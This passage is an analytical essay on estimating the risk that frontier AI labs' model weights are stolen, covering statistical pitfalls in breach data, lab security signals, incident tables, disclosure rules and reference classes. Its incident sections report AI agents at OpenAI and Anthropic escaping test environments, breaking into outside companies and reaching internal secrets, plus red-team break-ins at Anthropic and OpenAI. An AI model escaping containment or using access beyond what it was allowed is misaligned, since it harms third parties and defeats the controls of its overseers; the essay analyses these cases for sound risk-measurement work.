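Size alone can account for most of the differences between firms. The finding that size explained 71% of the variation in abuse comes from *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues, 2017), which studied 1,259 companies that host many websites on shared machines. The researchers also condensed 15 security indicators (Woods and Seymour reported tens) into four factors. These explained 10% to 19% of the variation that remained after size, depending on the type of abuse, or about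 3 to 5 percentage points of the total.

A signal that adds little to the explained variation can still deserve a large weight. In the same study, moving from the worst tenth of hosting companies to the best tenth on web application security was associated with a fourfold drop in phishing incidents. Size dominates the explained variation partly because the companies differ so much in size. Half of them host about 10,000 websites or fewer, and the largest hosts 33 million. Among companies of similar size, the same fourfold difference would explain a much larger share of the variation.

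Controlling for size can still leave a misleading result. The researchers counted sites with an outdated content management system, the software (such as WordPress) that lets an owner edit a site without writing code. In a regression that controlled for size, more outdated copies went with more phishing. When they added the number of sites that had any such software, more outdated copies went with less phishing. Only a site with the software can have an outdated copy, and such sites are more complex than plain pages and give attackers more to exploit, so the original correlation had largely measured complexity. The reversal doesn't justify leaving software outdated, because the regression may still omit other differences between the sites.

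### Careful firms find more breaches

Monitoring helps a firm stop attacks, but it also helps the firm discover the ones that succeed. Suppose firms with good monitoring have a 2% chance of a breach and discover 90% of their breaches, while other firms have a 4% chance and discover 40%. The recorded rates are then 1.8% and 1.6%, so the safer firms look slightly worse. In general,

$$\text{recorded relative risk} = \text{true relative risk} \times \frac{\text{share found with the signal}}{\text{share found without it}}$$

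Here that is 0.5 × 0.9/0.4, or about 1.13. More data would not help, because the extra firms would have the same difference in detection.

The Israeli survey is vulnerable to this problem because firms could report only attacks they had noticed, and malware detection is one of the six basic precautions. Insurance claims are probably less vulnerable, since firms notice ransomware and missing money. In the Marsh questionnaire study that Woods and Seymour reviewed, firms that monitored their laptops and servers were 2.23 times less likely to make a claim, the third-largest effect of 11 controls. If monitoring had mainly revealed hidden breaches, it should have ranked near the bottom. The problem is likely to be worse in records of espionage, the ordinary breaches that most resemble weight theft, because a firm whose files are secretly copied still has the originals and may not notice.

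A survey can also produce a false correlation because of who answers it. *More Security, less Harm?* (von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg, 2022) used telephone interviews with 5,000 German firms and analysed 493 that could put a cost on their worst recent incident. IT staff reported both stronger security and higher costs than other employees did, so a survey with a mix of respondents could link security to higher costs even if the two were unrelated. The study adjusted for the respondent's job, but with only one interview per firm, it couldn't show which group was more accurate.

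### Two signals can measure one weakness

Even a relative risk with none of these problems can mislead when an analyst combines it with others. For example, slow patching and outdated desktop software might each double a firm's risk of a breach, but tend to occur in the same firms because their IT teams are short of staff.

| Firms | Number | Breaches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | 7,600 | 76 | 1% |
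| Slow patching only | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Outdated software only | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Both | 1,600 | 64 | 4% |

The 2,000 firms that patch slowly have 72 breaches, a rate of 3.6%. The other 8,000 have 84, a rate of 1.05%. The measured relative risk of slow patching is 3.43, not 2, because most slow patchers also have outdated software. By the same arithmetic, the measured relative risk of outdated software is also 3.43.

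A score built from these two relative risks would multiply them to get 11.8. With the 1% baseline rate, it would give a firm with both signals an 11.8% probability of a breach, nearly three times the true risk. It would predict about 291 breaches in total when only 156 occur. If the baseline were lowered to correct the total, firms with both signals would still get 6.3% instead of 4%, and firms with neither would get about 0.5% instead of 1%.

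The same calculation gives an impossible result with real figures. The Marsh study found a ratio of 5.58 for removing unneeded services and ratios of 2.92, 2.23, 1.76, 1.56 and 1.44 for five other controls. Multiplying these ratios implies that a firm with all six controls is about 144 times less likely to make a claim than a firm with none. If the first firm had a 1% chance of a claim, the second would need a 144% chance. Marsh tested each control separately, so each ratio includes some of the benefit of the other controls.

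One remedy is to put all the signals into the same regression, which would recover the true multipliers of about 2 in the imaginary data. But only firms with one signal and not the other help separate the two effects, and those firms had just 16 breaches. With this much overlap, estimating each weight to a given precision takes a little over twice as many breaches as it would if the signals were unrelated.

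Another remedy is to combine overlapping signals before fitting weights. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues used factor analysis, which finds groups of measurements that rise and fall together and gives each group a single score. Their 15 indicators became four factors, so they had four weights to estimate instead of 15. The drawback is that a factor's weight can't show which of its indicators is worth fixing.

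### The multi-factor login puzzle

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone app. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reviews a Microsoft study in which it cut the risk of account takeover by 99%. In the Marsh study, firms that used it were only 1.44 times less likely to make an insurance claim, the weakest effect of the 11 controls. It was still the weakest when Marsh combined the answers to three more detailed questions about how firms used it.

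These results can both be true because attackers have other ways into a firm. The ratio of 1.44 means about 31% fewer claims. If 31% of claims began with the kind of account takeover that multi-factor login blocks, stopping 99% of those takeovers would reduce total claims by almost exactly that much.

Woods and Seymour suggest other reasons. A firm may answer "yes" to the question but leave some accounts unprotected. Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers than the average Microsoft account does. In a Google study, login prompts on a user's own device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted attacks, so targeted attacks got through four times as often (24% versus 6%).

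Differences between the firms may also matter, but some could make multi-factor login look more effective than it is. In a study of ransomware victims, 69% of those with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without, even though a login check has no obvious effect on whether a firm can restore its files. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms with multi-factor login have better security in general. That would also exaggerate how well multi-factor login appears to prevent claims.

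A yes-or-no signal for multi-factor login is therefore a poor choice for a frontier AI lab. Two labs could both answer "yes" even if one requires a physical security key for every account that can reach the model weights and the other sends text-message codes to people checking their email. A better signal would record which accounts are protected and how. Its weight should reflect targeted attacks, so Google's 76% is a more relevant starting point than Microsoft's 99%.

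### Threat, exposure and security

*SoK*, a 2021 review of cyber risk research by Woods and Böhme, proposed a causal model that separates these influences. The model starts with the threat, meaning the attacks a firm faces. A threat can lead to a compromise, in which an attack succeeds, and a compromise can lead to harm. Security makes each step less likely or less damaging. Exposure does the opposite, because a firm with more systems and more valuable assets gives attackers more ways in and more to take.

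In a simplified version of the first step, written as a logistic regression, the chance of a compromise $p$ depends on threat $T$, exposure $E$ and security $S$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_TT + w_EE - w_SS$$

An analyst can't observe $S$ directly. Moore (2024) explains in *Security Economics Knowledge Guide* that measures such as open network ports or hidden software versions are indicators of a firm's security level, and that in this model the level, rather than the indicators, affects the chance of a compromise. If the analyst leaves out $T$ and $E$, the weight of any signal correlated with them includes part of their effect.

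Woods and Böhme applied the model to earlier research and found that simple comparisons linked higher security spending, and even applying updates, to more compromises. In studies that accounted for threat and exposure, security was important in explaining which organisations were compromised, especially when the studies combined several indicators. The evidence comes partly from a small circle of researchers. Böhme co-wrote the hosting study, and Moore co-wrote both that study and the Israeli one.

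Threat is the hardest part to measure. Von Skarczinski and colleagues based their analysis on the same model but had no direct measure of threat, so they used firms' characteristics as a proxy. Their model explained 23% of the variation in the cost of incidents. Larger, better-resourced firms had both more security measures and higher costs, so an analysis that left out size could make security measures appear to raise costs.

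Some signals can cause breaches directly, so the model goes too far if it treats them all as symptoms. An attacker can break in through an unpatched server, and patching the server prevents that. Slow patching may both cause breaches directly and be a sign of an overstretched IT team, and a single correlation can't separate the two.

### When prediction is enough

An insurer could reply that it needs to know who will have a breach, not why. Even if slow patching is only a sign of an overstretched team, it identifies firms that are more likely to make a claim. In the table of sought-after firms, an insurer that knows only whether a firm has strong security is right to charge those that do slightly more, as long as its customers are the same mix of firms as the table.

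A measured correlation is enough to rank firms that nobody tries to change, if they resemble the firms in the data and the analyst recorded the signals before the outcomes. Reverse causation is still a problem, because defences that a firm bought after last year's breach are weak evidence about whether it will be breached next year. Detection bias may not matter to an insurer, which pays only for breaches that somebody discovers, but it matters to a government that wants to know whether a rival state has a lab's model, because the theft may have gone unnoticed.

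A measured correlation can give the wrong weight when the score is used to advise labs. Suppose slow patching goes with four times the odds of a breach, but unpatched software itself accounts for a factor of only 1.5, and an overstretched IT team accounts for the rest. If a lab buys an automatic patching tool, it no longer patches slowly, so its score drops by 1.4 (ln 4). Its actual log-odds of a breach fall by only 0.4 (ln 1.5), because the team is still overstretched. A lab that wanted to improve a published score would have every reason to buy the tool. If security spending had a positive weight, the advice would be even worse, since a lab could lower its score by cutting its security budget.

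Analysts can take this caution too far. Woods and Seymour argue that correlations are a reliable guide when technical understanding supports them, as it does for patching and for closing unneeded services. An analyst can be fairly confident that both help but less certain how much, and setting a signal weight requires a numerical estimate of the effect.

A score can also fail when it is applied to a different population from the one it was fitted to. Every frontier AI lab is likely to be a sought-after target, so the top row of the earlier table applies to them. In that row, strong security halves the risk, but a score fitted to all 2,000 firms would rate a well-defended lab as slightly riskier than a poorly defended one.

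Signals may also overlap differently at an AI lab. A lab might delay updates to the machines that train its models because interruptions are expensive, yet keep everything else up to date. At the imaginary firms with overlapping signals, slow patching on its own doubled the risk. The relative risk of 3.43 would be too high for this lab because it includes the effect of outdated software that the lab doesn't have.

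## What is known about the labs themselves

Records of security signals and breaches at frontier AI labs are patchy. Outsiders can see a lab's websites much better than the machines that hold its model weights, and much of what they know about break-ins comes from people who chose to disclose them.

### What outsiders can see

Rating companies scan the internet-facing machines that they can link to an organisation's domains. SecurityScorecard's *OpenAI Inc Security Rating*, a public profile of the lab, linked OpenAI to about 1,000 internet addresses in mid-2025. The profile describes four of the ten factors behind the company's scores: network security, patching speed, endpoint security and the reputation of internet addresses. All four were among the seven signals that correlated significantly with incidents at ordinary firms in SecurityScorecard's study with Marsh McLennan.

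An external scan may still miss the machines that matter most. Labs often rent computers from cloud providers to train and run their models. The internet addresses then belong to the provider, and a machine that stores model weights may not be reachable from the internet at all. If a scan did find a fault there, it might be counted against the provider, much as an attack on a city's website was counted against a hosting company in Liu and colleagues' data.

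Several attacks in 2026 reached AI companies through a supplier. Cathedral, a security start-up, was testing Anthropic under its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (2026), Cathedral's researchers failed for a few days, then used AI agents that got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, had data stolen after criminals attacked the cloud provider that hosted its development machines (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). A scan of either company's own domains would have revealed little about these weaknesses.

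One attack on OpenAI did start from a system that a scan could detect. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, another security start-up, got from OpenAI's public community forum to its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. But a scan can only record that a forum exists and perhaps that its software is old, so it would miss a flaw that nobody has discovered yet.

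An analyst can learn about a lab from leaked credentials (passwords, and the keys that programs use to log in) only if the analyst knows whose they are. Most people with a login at a large lab are customers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who steal customers' keys and resell the access. One thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Such thefts do not give anyone the model weights. The number of stolen keys in circulation probably depends mainly on how many customers a lab has, so a signal that counted every leaked login would penalise popular labs.

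Leaked employee keys deserve a separate signal in a risk score because they are evidence of how carefully a lab's own staff handle secrets. In 2025, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had left a key in a public code repository, where for about two months it could have let anyone query the company's private models. The key allowed only the use of the models.

### Promises, audits and staff warnings

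Labs also publish policies on how they will protect dangerous models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined 12 of these policies for the nonprofit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They treat information security against model theft as one of three kinds of protection a policy should specify, and warn that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does.

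The labs' security commitments differ in scope and detail, so an analyst who recorded only whether each lab has a security standard would lose most of the information. In 2025 Anthropic said that its security would stop most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies, but its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. That exclusion is especially relevant because two of the most serious cases at the labs since 2022 involved insiders. OpenAI said only that it had sufficiently reduced the risk. xAI claimed to be secure against motivated attackers who don't work for a state, but published no evidence.

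Audits would be better evidence because someone checks the practice, but outsiders can usually see only whether a lab has promised one. Seven of the 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored 0% on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also 0%. Certificates that most business software companies hold would not help much either, because they can't distinguish between labs if every lab has them.

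Staff can see much more of a lab's security than a scan can detect. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees had worried about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, which carries the agency's report. Anyone who could access OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three people said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools. OpenAI replied that it now reviews them regularly, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that its main repository does not contain the model weights.

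*Пробили захист за 12 годин*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Україна, says that a developer publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and criticised the use of ordinary workplace chat for critical work. The following month, Cathedral reached messages in Slack, the chat service Anthropic uses. One correct warning is weak evidence that such warnings predict breaches, because nobody has counted the warnings that were not followed by a breach.

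The dates of these disclosures make it harder to fit a score. The OpenAI employees' concerns go back to 2022, but some of the details only became public in November 2026, after the incidents they might have predicted. An analyst who records weak internal controls at OpenAI for 2023 is using information that no outsider had at the time, and that reporters looked for partly because of the later breaches. Security improvements can also follow breaches. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, a month after its own agents had broken into another company. A score that ignored the order of events could make this investment look like a cause of breaches, as with the Israeli firms that bought defences after an attack.

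### How existing scores reach a grade

Three public scores cover some of the labs, and each combines its indicators differently. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven reviewers give each company a letter grade in each area. They decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and the institute averages their grades. On a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, the summer 2026 edition gave Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral scored lowest, each below 0.7.

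The grades are expert judgements, and the weight given to each signal is unstated. None of the 37 indicators directly measures how well a company guards its model weights. The closest ones cover bug bounties, internal monitoring and how a company's safety policy treats risks. Ten of the 37 concern information sharing, including public commitments and policy positions, so a lab could improve its grade by publishing more, even if its chance of losing its model weights stayed the same.

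SaferAI's ratings are more explicit. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the 12 policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a critic can check every score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

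Anthropic ranks first in both, but this doesn't show that either score predicts breaches. Labs score higher in both for publishing detailed policies, so the two scores would tend to agree even if neither were related to security.

SecurityScorecard's profile of OpenAI doesn't show a grade or the signal weights used to calculate one. SecurityScorecard says it rates more than 11 million organisations. If it has fitted its weights to breaches, nearly all of those breaches must have happened at ordinary firms, which causes problems when the weights are applied to a lab. No theft from a frontier AI lab has been confirmed, so none of the three organisations can have fitted weights to such thefts.

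### What has happened since 2022

Model weights have leaked from at least three AI companies. In October 2022 intruders took source code and image-generating models from NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools, and the files soon circulated online. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone posted a copy that anyone could download. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French lab Mistral posted a model that Mistral had shared with the customer. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and said the model was old.

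Other early cases involved secrets about AI technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to NDTV. The charges concerned designs for chips and data centres and did not allege that he took model weights. In 2023, an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, while the New York Times, which first reported the breach in 2024, described the breached system as an internal forum. This kind of loss can help a rival build a similar model without giving it a copy.

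In April 2026 a small group began using Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected companies because of its hacking ability. According to Miller (2026), in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, the group had help from an employee of an Anthropic contractor and gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. Miller writes for an investment site and relies largely on other outlets' reporting, so the details are less certain than those in a court filing. Anthropic had also accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of its source code for about three hours.

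OpenAI said that its models had escaped from a testing environment that summer and hacked another AI company, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The models ran code on 41 of its production servers and also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

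OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own tests, and Anthropic found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, 2026). One model had reached a live database, and another had published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

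Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in an alleged insider case after OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The L.A. Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) reports that his lawyer denies any foreign plot. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights.

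Fireworks is the hardest case to classify. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that the intruders in the company's first October breach gained access to some customers' datasets and "partially created artificial intelligence models". It is unclear whether they copied any usable weights.

| Company and date | Who reached what | How it came to light | Did model weights leave? | Source |
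|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee took technical documents | Arrest in March 2024 | None alleged | NDTV |
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Intruders took code and image models | Files appeared online | Yes | Company statement |
| OpenAI, 2023 | An outsider took details of GPT-4 from staff messages | Press report in 2024 | None reported | NDTV |
| Meta, March 2023 | An unknown person posted the LLaMA models | Files appeared online | Yes | Press reports cited by RAND |
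| Mistral, January 2024 | A customer's employee posted a model | File appeared online | Yes | Press reports cited by RAND |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Outsiders used Claude Mythos | Press report | None reported | Miller |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents reached servers and secrets at both companies | Company announcements | None reported | International Business Times |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Hacktron's testers reached the code repository | Testers' blog post | None reported | Plumb |
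| Anthropic, disclosed July and September 2026 | Claude models entered outside organisations | Anthropic's announcements | None reported | Alspach, Muncaster |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An engineer allegedly hid a recorder | Staff found the device | No sign, says OpenAI | Department of Justice, L.A. Times |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Cathedral's testers reached sales, staff and IT data and Slack | Press report on the testers' findings | No, says Anthropic | TechRadar |
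| Fireworks, October 2026 | Criminals took customer data in two breaches | Company notices | Unclear | Greig, UNN |

Fitting a score to the table requires caution with its last two columns. When the weights were apparently not stolen, the evidence is usually the victim's own statement or the absence of any contrary report. "No indications" means that OpenAI's monitoring found nothing, and a lab with poor monitoring could honestly say the same after a theft.

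The people in the second column are also a biased sample of attackers. In *AI #192*, from late October 2026, the blogger thezvi observed that security testers had carried out most of the important recent hacks. Testers want credit or a bounty, so they report what they find. Hacktron stopped before reading the source code, but a foreign intelligence service that used the same route would have had no reason to stop and would have kept quiet about the breach.

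OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, also have the most entries in the table. A regression on these data would probably give a good grade a positive signal weight, as if careful labs were easier to breach. More likely, both labs have more entries because they are famous, attract many testers and publish some of what goes wrong. A bug bounty can even raise a lab's grade while adding to its record of incidents. The index rewards a company for having one, and Cathedral reported its break-in through Anthropic's.

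### What counts as a theft

The theft of NovelAI's model weights fits the definition of weight theft, but NovelAI was never a frontier AI lab. The Meta and Mistral leaks don't fit, because both companies had already given the weights to outsiders. RAND counted those leaks because it asked only whether a leading model had permanently left its developer's control.

A good test for including an event is whether the signals in the score could have affected it. Faster patching at Meta would not have stopped an approved researcher from passing on the files. If an analyst includes the leak, the regression will treat Meta's patching speed and leaked passwords in early 2023 as possible warning signs. A government worried about dangerous models spreading should still count such leaks, but in a separate estimate based on signals such as how many outsiders receive the weights and how carefully the lab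 vets them.

The same test excludes distillation, in which a rival sends a model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The rival gets some of the model's abilities but not its weights, and never needs to enter the lab's network. Limits on customer accounts might stop distillation, but an outside scan doesn't measure those limits.

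Break-ins by a lab's own agents are harder to classify. An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents belongs in Hugging Face's breach record, but it is also evidence that OpenAI failed to contain its models, which could matter for the risk that a model copies its own weights to outside machines. The agents' access to secrets inside OpenAI is more directly relevant, because they got past some of the same internal barriers that a thief would face. No one has reported that any weights left OpenAI.

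The next table applies these rules to the incidents above. Each row adds a new kind of event to those in the previous row. The first column of counts covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (with the rest of Google), the second all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the third those nine plus NovelAI and Fireworks. The higher figure in the last column applies if the Fireworks intruders copied usable weights.

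| Events included | Three labs | Nine companies | All companies in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights that the company kept to itself | 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| Adding leaks by people with authorised copies | 0 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Adding unauthorised use of a restricted model | 1 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Adding copying through outputs (one event per lab) | 4 | 7 | 8 or 9 |
| Adding break-ins elsewhere by a lab's own agents | 9 | 12 | 13 or 14 |

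The number of AI model thefts for the same three labs ranges from zero to nine, depending on the counting rule. Even the nine reflects an arbitrary choice to count distillation campaigns by victim, and counting them by copier would give a different number. Two people could report totals that far apart in good faith, so anyone publishing a score should state the counting rule before giving a rate.

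The table leaves out cases in which someone reached a lab's secrets but not its models. The three labs have had four: the Google documents, the 2023 OpenAI breach, Hacktron and Cathedral. The alleged recorder would be a fifth. These cases differ too much from weight theft to count as the same event, but an analyst can treat some of them as near misses, meaning events that complete some of the steps toward a theft.

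The choice of labs changes both the number of leaks and the number of lab-years observed. From 2023 to 2026, three labs supply about 12 lab-years with no leaks. Widening the set to nine companies supplies at most 36 lab-years with two leaks, and two leaks in 36 lab-years is 5.6% a year. But the added lab-years are less informative than they appear, because several of the nine companies publish the weights of many of their models. Nobody needs to steal published weights, so a year without a theft at such a company is evidence only about the models it has kept private.

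An analyst also has to decide which labs count as frontier labs. The index leaves out Moonshot, a Chinese company that, according to CBS News, claims "frontier-level performance" in some categories for its model Kimi K3. Because the model is downloadable, adding Moonshot would increase the number of lab-years without adding much exposure to theft.

### What labs must report, and how late it arrives

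A lab that loses its model weights may have no duty to tell the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But unauthorised access to model weights, or their removal, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft by a foreign state that caused no known deaths or injuries would not count. The state also keeps individual reports out of its public records.

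SB 53 does create another kind of pressure by requiring large developers to publish a safety policy. Stelling and colleagues note that developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation of their own policy, though the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Under this provision, a lab would risk a fine for staying silent about a theft only if its policy had promised to disclose it.

The European Union's rules are closer to what an analyst would want. Companies that sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to sending the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights. The office need not publish these reports, so regulators may build a better record of incidents than any outside researcher can.

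Companies listed on a US stock exchange must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. This rule already covers the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division. It did not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic during the period in the table because they were private, but Anthropic's planned IPO will eventually bring it under the rule. Each company decides for itself whether an incident is material, and the government can delay disclosure on national security grounds, which might well apply if a rival state stole model weights.

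In practice, labs have used a good deal of discretion in deciding whom to tell about breaches. OpenAI's leaders told staff in April 2023 about that year's breach, but didn't inform the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. After Cathedral's test, Anthropic informed federal agencies, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 确认其内部系统遭访问*, a Chinese report based on The Washington Post. The public learned of it from the Post.

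The delays vary a great deal.

| Incident | Starting point | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google documents | First copying, May 2022 | March 2024 | About 22 months |
| OpenAI staff messages | Leaders told staff, April 2023 | July 2024 | About 15 months |
| Break-ins by Claude models | Tests dating back to April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | At least 3 months |
| Hacktron at OpenAI | July 2026 | September 2026 | About 2 months |
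| Cathedral at Anthropic | Report to Anthropic, early October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | About 3 weeks |
| Recorder at OpenAI | Installed about 28 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | About 15 days |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI named its models, 21 July | 8 to 10 days |

Disclosure seems to get faster in the table partly because the table was compiled in November. It can include a breach from summer 2026 only if the breach was disclosed quickly. Any slower disclosures from that summer are still to come.

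The two cases that took longest to surface are also the most like espionage. If a similar case now took 22 months to surface, a theft that began in January 2025 could still be secret. With a 15-month delay, the same would be true of a theft that began in August 2025. An analyst who counts 2025 and 2026 as two full years without a theft may therefore be missing much of the evidence for that period.

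Even a company's customers can wait weeks for the full facts about a breach. Fireworks discovered its first breach on 6 October and suffered the second later that month. Greig reports that Notion, a software company that used Fireworks' services, heard about an incident on 2 November and learned four days later that intruders might have reached its customers' data. An analyst who recorded "no customer data lost" for Notion on 3 November would have had to correct the entry within the week, so the dataset needs the dates of both the entry and the incident.

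## Choosing which firms' history to borrow

The three leading labs have had no confirmed theft of model weights in about 12 lab-years, so an analyst has to take a baseline for them from other organisations. The choice of organisations can matter more than any security signal. In SecurityScorecard's study with Marsh McLennan, 1.6% of firms with less than $100 million in yearly revenue had an incident, compared with 9.9% of those with more than $1 billion.

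### One lab, many classes

OpenAI is a software company, a company with billions in revenue, a large cloud customer and a holder of secrets that foreign states want. Each description puts it in a different group of organisations with its own breach rate. The group whose history an analyst uses to estimate an organisation's risk is called a reference class, and the reference class problem is that the estimate depends on which group the analyst picks.

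The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Anything has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both figures could be true, but John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, couldn't tell from them whether he should go. He needs the rate for English people with consumption, and there may be too few recorded cases to estimate it.

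Hans Reichenbach, a 20th-century philosopher of science, suggested using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". This rule doesn't always determine which class to use for a lab. For example, the class of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue overlaps with the class of firms in the information sector, but neither contains the other. The rule also doesn't specify how many cases are needed for reliable statistics.

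Asking experts for a probability doesn't avoid the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects most accounts of probability, including some that treat a probability as a degree of belief. An expert who puts a lab's yearly risk at 2% has usually compared the lab with something. Hájek's answer is to treat every probability as conditional on a description. On this view, OpenAI has one probability of theft as a software company and another as an espionage target, and there is no single true figure. He conceded that this doesn't settle which description should guide a decision. But it means a score should come with its reference class, because nobody can check the probability without it.

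*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when a model predicts for many individuals at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with 12,000 clients can check its forecasts against the record for large firms, software firms and large software firms, and correct any that are wrong. An analyst with nine labs and no thefts doesn't have the data to make these checks.

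### The outside view

Project planners have worked on a similar problem for decades. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people forecast badly because they concentrate on the details of their own plan (the inside view) and neglect how similar plans turned out (the outside view). In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) described reference class forecasting, a procedure based on this idea. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes and places the new project within it.

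Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that the work would take 18 to 30 months, but it took eight years. After they had guessed, one of them, an expert on curricula, thought back over similar teams. About 40% had never finished, and he couldn't recall any that had finished in less than seven years.

Security staff at a lab take the inside view when they review their controls and conclude that theft is unlikely. To take the outside view, they would count how many companies with similar controls had secrets stolen.

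The result still depends heavily on the class. In Flyvbjerg's database of transport projects, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail and 20.4% for roads, so a planner who classed a project as rail instead of road would more than double the correction. Flyvbjerg also accepted that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes and that a good class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and both limits apply to weight theft.

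*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers on the method and found mostly favourable but mixed results. In one comparison, the method beat two standard forecasting techniques only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. A study of 52 projects found that matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, since fewer projects remained in each class. Another study followed a large Danish public project and found no improvement.

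One case in the review is close to the labs' situation. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan proposed forecasting the cost of one from the costs of other projects of similar novelty and complexity. They chose those projects by what drives cost, which is how hard something is to build. For the theft of model weights, the comparison group would be companies that hold a similar kind of secret and face similar attackers, whatever they sell.

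Critics of reference class forecasting also warn that people with a stake in the result can manipulate it. A lab that wanted a low score could compare itself with consultancies, and an opponent could compare it with defence contractors. An analyst can limit this by choosing the class and publishing the reasons before looking at the breach rates. Planners also have better records than security analysts, because a railway's owner knows its final cost, while a theft of files can go unnoticed.

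### Narrower classes fit better and estimate worse

SecurityScorecard split its firms by industry and by revenue. The incident counts and intervals below are calculated from its published rates and numbers of firms.

| Class | Firms | Incidents | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | About 12,000 | About 372 | 3.1% | 2.8–3.4% |
| Information | 516 | About 25 | 4.92% | 3.3–7.1% |
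| Professional, scientific and technical services | 2,173 | About 64 | 2.94% | 2.3–3.7% |
| Revenue of $500 million to $1 billion | 559 | About 52 | 9.3% | 7.2–12.0% |
| Revenue above $1 billion | 955 | About 95 | 9.9% | 8.2–12.0% |

The study doesn't state whether these rates are yearly, so they are useful for comparing classes but shouldn't go into a score as yearly base rates.

A lab could belong to either the information industry or the professional services industry. Labs publish software, which the official US classification puts under information, but they also do scientific research and custom programming, which it puts under professional services. Moving a lab from one industry to the other changes its estimated breach rate by a factor of 1.7.

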